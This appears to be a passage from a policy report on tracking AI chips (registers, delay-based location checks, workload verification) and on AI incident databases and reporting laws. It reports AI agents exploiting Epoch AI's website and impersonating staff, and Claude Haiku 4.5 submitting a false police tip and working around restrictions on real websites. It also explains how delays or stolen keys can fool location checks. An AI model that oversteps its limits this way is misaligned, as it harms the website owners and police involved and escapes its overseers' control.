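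No government appears to run such a register for AI chips, but Nvidia has begun to collect some of the same information for its own purposes. In November 2026 it was asking neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers and the capacity each customer needs. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a report by The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment on it.

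A new Commerce Department rule gives the neoclouds their own reason to know their customers. Since 19 November, an overseas data centre has needed a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 counts for nearly 16,000 points under the export rules, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

Knowing who owns a chip is often not enough. The White House has said that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which Fist and colleagues call the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand that it accessed through a cloud service. Even a perfect register of owners would not have revealed a problem, because the chips could have been exactly where they were supposed to be.

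Smugglers can also register under a false description. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, explains the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The register would still list the shell company and its address outside China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also traced restricted chips through university purchases and through the complicated ownership of an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth. A register would make cases like the importer's easier to investigate, because officials could add up the purchases of related companies.

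There seems to be no published estimate of what a full register would cost, but one reseller's complaint gives some evidence of the burden on honest buyers. The November rules also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller, has its Asian hub in Malaysia. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He would accept the delay if it got chips to the right people.

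A register limited to large purchases is a low-regret measure. It would help enforce export controls and let officials check developers' reports against the number of chips those developers own. The register becomes harder to defend as it expands to everyone who rents a chip, because a customer list shows which companies are planning large AI projects, and a government or a supplier with scarce chips to allocate could misuse that knowledge. The Kimi K3 case shows why officials will still want the list.

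### Checking where chips are

Satellite navigation is no use for locating AI chips, because data-centre walls block the signal and cheap equipment can fake it. The favoured alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message. This works in four steps.

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
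3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and records the time taken.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip has spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km. In general

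maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds / 2)

The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is inconclusive. The check is therefore more useful for confirming that honest owners have their chips where they should be than for proving that a chip was smuggled.

IAPS illustrates this with real network measurements from a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip there must be within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. If the owner had registered that chip in Japan, an investigator would have reason to question the owner.

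The Shanghai limit is more than three times the true distance of about 1,370 km. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and it waits in queues along the way. In the data IAPS used, round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A slow connection can therefore make a chip fail the check even when its owner has reported its location truthfully. Adding landmarks narrows down the location because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle, and nearby landmarks give small circles.

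An opponent can loosen the limit further by delaying the chip's replies. This makes the chip look farther away or its position less certain, so a regulator can treat any slow reply as a failed check. Faster connections are a greater problem. A private fibre line removes much of the usual delay, and a radio or laser link can in principle carry signals faster than light travels in fibre. IAPS considers using the speed of light in a vacuum instead, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can exceed it. But the 10-millisecond reply would then allow a distance of 1,500 km, and chips with honest owners might fail more than half the time.

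False alarms on that scale would overwhelm investigators. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 chips out of a million, and all of these fail the check, along with 5 percent of the legitimate chips. About one failure in six would then be a smuggled chip. If half the legitimate chips failed, only about one in fifty would be. Chips are usually kept by the thousand in data centres, so an investigator could settle many alarms in one visit, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few people to send.

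The timing is also no evidence of a chip's location if an opponent extracts the chip's secret key or takes control of a landmark. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS describes, researchers attacked systems that try to work out where a computer is. They added delays that shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Proving only that a chip isn't in a forbidden country is easier and less vulnerable to this attack.

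### Trials and costs

Researchers have demonstrated that communication delays can be used to check the location of H100 chips, with ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia has offered its own free tool, Fleet Intelligence, since 2025, and has promoted it mainly as a way for owners to monitor the health of their chips. The tool estimates location from server-reported data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it.

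Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists large gaps in the announcement. Nvidia gave no start date and did not name the chips covered or say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. It also did not say how many chips it has sold in total, so the 100,000 could be a small share. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families. CSET estimates that delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not neighbouring data centres from each other.

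These trials are good evidence that location checks are technically possible. They are much weaker evidence that the checks would work against smugglers, because the owners of the chips were cooperating. IAPS expects even an imperfect check to deter companies that fear being caught. A state that doesn't mind being caught would still have to build and maintain its deception, which would make smuggling harder but might not stop it.

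Estimates of the checks' cost vary, but all are low. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a system to show that chips were outside forbidden countries would need several dozen landmarks at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports, is 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price even 40 servers would cost $1 million in a single year, so the first estimate looks low. Renting space on existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might reduce the cost.

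Chip makers would also have to update the software built into their chips. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a former Intel engineer who now works on chip security at the Future of Life Institute, says this would not be much work, because the chips already have the necessary hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks, or something like them, for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

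By 5 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. Two days earlier Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he had not publicly supported the measures before. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and that the text of the defence bill was due within days.

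The Act may turn out weaker than its supporters hope. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft that lets companies comply through data centre inspections, delay-based checks, or their own statements about where the chips are. Those statements would add little to what a smuggler's shell company already provides.

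The chip industry has made two kinds of objection, one of them practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics also doubted that companies could meet the bill's original deadline of 180 days, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. But Petrie told Transformer that the secret key is already in Nvidia's chips, and IAPS thinks six months could be enough. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, and it makes the practical objection look weak.

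The other objection is about trust. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will see a tracked chip as one that America controls. Those customers could turn to the Chinese company Huawei, although its chips were well behind Nvidia's in 2025. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips that year, the company replied that they contained no back doors, which are hidden ways into a device, or kill switches, which let someone turn a device off from a distance. It added that both were bad ideas.

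Supporters of the Act reply that a location check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. The landmark receives a signature and a reply time, but none of the customer's data. They are right about the check itself, but customers may reasonably worry about what could be added later. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down if its location can't be verified, much as some printers reject ink cartridges from another region. Once the location check exists, it would be easier for a government to add region locking. Congress could address this concern by forbidding remote disabling in the same law.

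Location checks are a no-regret measure for anyone who supports export controls. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Even the higher estimate of $12.5 million a year is about 0.3 percent of the value of chips smuggled at that rate. It is no longer in serious dispute that smuggling occurs. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of it, but on 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed it was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

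People who dislike export controls benefit less from the checks, but they may still benefit, because a government that can verify where chips are has less need to restrict sales to whole countries. Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its Malaysian customers win approval. Opponents of the controls benefit only if officials relax the broader rules in return. The checks could also become less valuable if Washington lost interest in keeping chips from China, which Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought possible in 2025.

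The danger of surveillance is small as long as the checks cover only data-centre chips and locate them to within 20 miles at best. The danger would grow if governments extended the checks to personal computers or collected information about who was using each chip.

### Counting chips from outside

Registers and location checks cover only chips that someone has declared. A government that wanted to hide a large data centre would not register its chips or submit them to location checks. Fist and colleagues therefore want US intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip supplies. The agencies already track nuclear weapons material in a similar way.

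Each method gives a wide range, and the uncertainties multiply quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a satellite picture shows enough cooling and electrical equipment for 100 to 140 megawatts, and each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts. The building could then hold 50,000 to 100,000 chips. If the chips run at 30 to 50 percent of their full speed, the highest estimate of useful computing is more than three times the lowest, and the analyst still has to guess which chips are inside.

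Sales records give only a rough count of chips. A company that sells $10 billion worth of chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each has sold between 250,000 and 400,000. The records also miss later transfers. Fist and colleagues put the American advantage over China at 50 to 100 times in producing AI computing power, but only about ten times in the computing power that companies can use. The difference comes from approved sales, smuggling, overseas rentals and chips that foreign factories may have made for Chinese front companies. Counting only production would therefore overstate the American lead by a factor of five to ten.

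Combining the methods narrows the range, because a false sales record will not match the power supply. But outside estimates are better for spotting a very large secret data centre than for proving that a country has exceeded an agreed limit by 20 percent. A developer willing to train slowly could also use a small data centre. About 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would perform 10^26 operations in a year and, on the same assumptions about power, need only 11 to 16 megawatts.

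Agencies can do this work without anyone's permission and without placing new burdens on companies, and most of it would help enforce export controls.

### Checking what chips are doing

The same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Governments that agreed to limit one kind of training would have to know which of these a data centre was doing, and the calls in 2026 to pace AI development presuppose some way of finding out. A company will not let a competitor or a hostile government read its code and data, so the check has to reveal the type of work while keeping the rest secret. Fist and colleagues describe several approaches:

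- The chip signs a statement about the code it is running. Current chips can do this in a limited way.
- An inspector picks pieces of the declared work at random and runs them again to see whether the results match.
- An AI system that both sides trust examines confidential records and reports only its verdict.
- A meter on the data centre's power supply indicates the type of work from the pattern of electricity use.

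Random checks can detect even a small amount of cheating. If a company has falsified 1 percent of its training records, an inspector who reruns 100 randomly chosen pieces of training has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and rerunning 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. But rerunning a piece of training requires the model's weights and data, which the company wants to keep secret, so the inspector would have to use a sealed computer that neither side could tamper with. Random checks also miss any work done on chips the company never declared, so they depend on a good count of the chips.

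None of these technologies is mature, and most don't yet have a working prototype. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them. The equipment is also expensive. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes tens of millions. A university laboratory can't afford that, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for it.

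As a remedy, Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead with the industry. It would decide what governments need to verify and by when, give grants, and arrange shared test equipment, partly using hardware donated by AI companies. It would also offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying the type of work a chip is doing from its routine measurements. Later it would coordinate a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify, to test whether the parts function together at an acceptable cost. They also want research programmes at the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation.

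The proposal gives no total price. Another 50 researchers would cost about $17 million a year, at the $342,000 a year that CNAS allowed for each CAISI employee. With a test cluster, the early work might cost several tens of millions of dollars, far less than an SL5 data centre but several times CAISI's current budget. Philanthropists would fund much of the work under the proposal, and CAISI would have to find the staff to lead it.

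A working prototype would show that a check can be done, but not that it can withstand a government determined to cheat. Unlike someone trying to steal a developer's model weights, that government would control the building and the machines, and could spend years taking the chips apart in private. The most useful part of the proposal is therefore a contest in which teams try to cheat. Each team, perhaps a national AI institute or an AI company, would run real AI work on its own small cluster under a mock agreement. It could win money by breaking the agreement undetected, or by proving that another team had broken it.

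If a team cheated successfully, designers would know what to repair, but failure by every team would be weaker evidence because a state could use more money, more time and secret methods. This is why Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre. They cite as a precedent Project Vela, in which the Pentagon developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and releases radioactive material, whereas a forbidden training run can look much like a permitted one from outside.

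Paying for this research now is a low-regret measure because the sums are small, the lead time is long, and some of the results would have other uses. Chips that can prove what code they are running would help cloud customers protect their data and developers protect their weights. Better proof of how chips are used could also help enforce the new limits on renting them to Chinese companies. Even if nobody ever signed an agreement that needed verification, the government would have lost only part of the money.

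Requiring data centres to install workload checks would be premature. Nobody knows yet what the checks would cost to run, how much they would slow the chips, or how often they would wrongly flag an honest company. They also pose the greatest surveillance risk of the four measures, because a badly designed check could let a government see what businesses, scientists and political groups are using AI for. A design that reveals only the type of work would reduce that risk, but outsiders would need to be able to inspect it before installation became mandatory.

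## Operating records: AI incident databases and mandatory reports

Counting chips helps a government work out who could build a dangerous system, while incident reports describe what existing systems have done wrong. Public databases have collected such reports for several years, mostly from news stories, so they have a track record to judge. Laws requiring companies to report incidents are much newer, and regulators have published almost nothing about the reports they receive.

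### One incident, from event to entry

In late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and impersonated members of its staff. Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, was running the agents to see how they behaved. It had not warned Epoch about the first of three such events or asked its permission. Epoch published an account, and the AI Incident Database, a free public collection, now lists the case as Incident 1828.

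In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the database's founder, Sean McGregor (2026), explains that anyone can submit a report, which a person reviews before people and software classify it. Several reports can describe the same incident, so the database holds far more reports than incidents.

Epoch did not name the models or their developers, because it had not confirmed which ones were involved. A developer therefore can't learn from the entry whether its model needs fixing. If Epoch had said nothing, the database would probably have no entry.

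### The main public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger, more automated one. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events that involve AI. It also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

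MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses an AI model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity, but adds no incidents of its own. Other collections include the AIAAIC Repository and the Political Deepfakes Database.

| Collection | Source of entries | Classified by | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors' research, mostly press reports | People and software | Numbered up to 1828 in November 2026 |
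| OECD monitor | News articles, collected automatically | Software | About 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026 |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | An AI model | Same incidents as its source |

The OECD's total is about ten times as large, partly because it includes hazards and partly because its automated screening accepts more cases. For example, the OECD monitor counted a claim that Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers, where a human editor might have waited for confirmation. The AI-written explanation described the information as "unverified and anonymous" but classed the case as an incident because the claim described actual job losses.

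Human editing is cheap by government standards but hard to fund. McGregor's talk credits one person, Daniel Atherton, as the editing team, alongside a wider community of contributors. In *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), he describes a tight budget, without giving a total, and says hosting costs jumped in December 2025. More than 400,000 people had used the database that year. McGregor hopes that companies selling risk and compliance services will sponsor it in return for early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Those companies sell more when customers are worried about AI, so the editors would have to keep control over what counts as an incident.

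### What the counts cannot show

The number of new entries depends on where the editors look. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters among them as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases.

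Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 had covered 108 incidents. The 37 percent increase could come from more harm, more press coverage or more searching. Editors also keep adding old cases, including some from 2020 and 2021, so the latest year always looks incomplete. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past years' figures keep changing for this reason.

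The counts also aren't adjusted for how much AI is in use. Suppose AI agents cause 10 incidents in a million tasks one year and 40 incidents in ten million tasks the next. Incidents have quadrupled, but the rate per task has fallen by 60 percent. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this compares types of news articles and doesn't account for how much people use AI.

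Driverless cars are an exception, because companies record how far they travel. Atherton's batch of 148 includes at least six incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis. But Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, but nobody could make the comparison without mileage. Developers hold most of the equivalent figures for chatbots and agents.

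There seems to be no good estimate of what share of all AI incidents any database includes. A method that biologists use to count animals could provide a rough one. If one list has 1,000 incidents, another has 2,000, and 500 are on both, then the second list includes half of the incidents on the first. This suggests that it includes about half of all incidents, for a true total of about 4,000. But the method assumes that the lists are independent, and both of the large collections depend on the press. Incidents known only inside a company will be missing from both, so the estimate will be too low.

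### How consistent and how useful the records are

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether experts classify incidents the same way. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents, then rated the severity of the harm and the system's risk level under EU law. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for severity, which is only fair, and 0.56 for EU risk level. Incomplete reports probably contributed to the disagreement.

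MIT then compared eight AI models' answers with those the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On the EU risk level, four of the models did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did better. On every scale, it agreed with the reviewers' final answers at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the result may not hold for other incidents. Even if it does, a chart of "severe" AI incidents depends on judgements on which two experts would often disagree.

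The records have helped people who write definitions and standards. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), McGregor says the OECD built its common reporting framework partly on the database's work, and that this led to standards projects at two international bodies. This does not show that a developer changed a product because of an entry, or that anyone avoided harm as a result. McGregor also concedes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not joined in sharing incidents as he had hoped.

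McGregor blames fear of legal liability, which also leads lawyers to advise companies not to write down dangers. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

Even so, a public database is close to a no-regret measure, because banks, courts and schools can use most of its records even if AI never becomes more dangerous than it is now. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch, 27 were scams or impersonation, 25 were political manipulation and 12 were sexual images or abuse. Only 11 fell under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the group closest to the severe risks that most preparations are meant for. Because so few records fall in that group, the databases are a weak source of early warning about frontier models.

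### Legal duties to report

California was the first US state to require reports from frontier developers. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

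The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so espionage alone would not trigger a report. Loss of control over a model must also result in death or injury to count. The other two categories are catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

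New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find incidents that a company had missed or left out of its reports.

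Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

Two federal bills would go further than California. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would drop California's condition that theft or loss of control must have hurt someone before it has to be reported, and would create a confidential reporting channel that the public could use. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, has a longer reporting deadline but a much wider scope. It would cover attempts by a model to escape oversight, the discovery of dangerous abilities, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

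| Rule | Deadline | Events covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception of the developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Deaths, serious harm, disruption of vital infrastructure, serious security breaches | In use |
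| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | As in California, but without the injury condition | Bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Also evasion of oversight, dangerous abilities and near misses | Bill |

Neither bill has got far. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026) and shows that the House sent Moran's bill to the same committee in June (*Bill Texts*, 2026). Committee approval would not guarantee a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

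A federal law could also replace the state duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from two of the same sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would at least let state attorneys general receive copies of the federal reports.

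McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system, because companies and agencies already share information about ordinary software flaws. A third bill, the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, takes a similar approach. It would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. NIST would also have to support common definitions. As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

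### What regulators have received

The number of reports made under SB 53 is not yet public. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no summaries so far. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts the reports themselves from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act's first summary would not be due until 2028, and it would contain only anonymous totals.

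Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank and withholds details of security failures that could help other attackers. But it also means other developers may not learn about a danger they share. If California's first summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to notice, or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

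In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions Claude had taken on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

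California's law would not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the tip did not make a catastrophe more likely. The EU code probably would not have either. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would depend on whether a single unwanted web form counts as "loss of control", which the bill's list of definitions does not include. The bill also covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so a small model might not qualify.

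Moran's bill comes closest. It covers attempts by a model to circumvent safeguards, which include many of the cases Anthropic described, though perhaps not the tip itself. The Commerce Department would first have to decide that the bill applied to Haiku 4.5. The bill also excludes behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to provoke it, so Anthropic and the government could disagree about which cases count.

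None of these rules would have prevented the delay in detecting the tip. Their deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred, so a company that checks its logs every two months can report an incident two months after it happened without breaking a 72-hour rule. A law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting to prevent this, and monitoring costs much more than filling in a form. The rules also leave a gap in the Epoch case, because the duties fall on developers and Trajectory Labs was testing models that others had made.

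The tip did no damage, but it was evidence that a model might act on real websites without permission. Other developers who knew about it could have checked their own systems for the same behavior in July.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what their company has missed or chosen not to report. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), who proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, asked where a whistleblower at an AI company would go. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

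SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are responding to the warning. But the protection from punishment covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same problem might not qualify. Someone who wanted to report the Philadelphia tip would have faced a further difficulty, because it posed no catastrophic danger.

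In the EU, people can send the European Commission's AI Office confidential reports of breaches of the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's public channel could serve the same purpose in the United States, but officials would have to read developers' reports and could ignore all others.

Protecting whistleblowers costs the government very little, and a company that obeys the law loses little by it. It also makes mandatory reports more reliable, because a manager who considers hiding an incident must allow for a colleague reporting it. The main drawbacks are false accusations and leaks of trade secrets, and a confidential channel to a trained official can limit both.

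### Confidential reports in aviation

People who want incident reporting for AI usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood their clearance to descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

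The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, took over receiving and analysing the reports. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding. Its analysts can call people who file reports to ask questions before removing the names.

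A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days also escapes a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it some other way. This immunity applies only if the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The system therefore mainly records near misses, reported by people who would otherwise have had good reason to keep quiet.

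By the late 1990s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 30,000 reports a year and cost roughly $2 million, according to *To Err Is Human* (2000), a study of medical mistakes by the US Institute of Medicine. That is less than $70 a report. Reports later rose to around 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and airlines, and publishes a monthly newsletter so that pilots can learn from one another's mistakes.

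Flying became far safer over the same period, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports, because engines, navigation, cockpit warnings and crew training also improved. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a mistake is, and NASA itself warns against using it that way. Better evidence of the reports' value is that pilots kept reporting in growing numbers, and that the reports include near misses accident investigators would never have seen.

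### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Reports are of limited use unless someone can find out why the event happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to investigate computer break-ins the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. President Biden ordered it created in 2021, and its members came from government and industry.

The board completed three investigations. The first examined a flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and the second examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The third covered a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken account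 of how the hackers probably got the key, and corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

A form that Microsoft filled in on its own within 72 hours would probably not have revealed any of this. The board uncovered it without legal power to demand documents. But no law protected the board, and the Trump administration dismissed its members before they had finished their inquiry into the telephone intrusions. Some critics had objected that industry members might have to judge their competitors.

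### Applying the lessons to AI

Aviation's record suggests that protection from punishment produces more reports, and Moran's bill offers developers broad protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, in court or before a regulator, but they could still use evidence found independently. The government also could not use the information to regulate that developer, except to address a risk to national security or public safety. Aviation's narrower rule protects pilots from penalties but lets the FAA change its rules based on what they report. The FRONTIER Act's section on reporting keeps reports confidential but includes no comparable immunity, so companies may report no more than the law requires.

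Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A report from one of hundreds of thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but there are only a few frontier developers, and competitors could often guess which one had an incident. With so few companies, there may also be too few serious incidents to reveal a pattern, so each one deserves a proper investigation. That supports having a small board with its own legal powers, alongside a channel for individual employees that works more like NASA's. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) likewise recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports.

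The government's share of the cost would be small. At CNAS's figure of $342,000 a year per CAISI employee, ten analysts and investigators would cost $3.4 million a year. Developers would spend more than that on monitoring and legal advice, but the careful ones would also benefit. McGregor said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good statistics, the public will blame the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one.

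## Exercises and a real test: how prepared governments were in 2026

Incident records cover only past events, so governments prepare for unprecedented ones with tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts talk through an invented crisis. Several governments took part in exercises on AI in 2024 and 2025. In April 2026 a real AI model put some of the same institutions under pressure, so it is possible to check which preparations they used.

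### Simulated crises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian computer networks in the United States, ran the federal government's first AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia responding to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. They came from companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia, and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They practised deciding what information to share and with whom.

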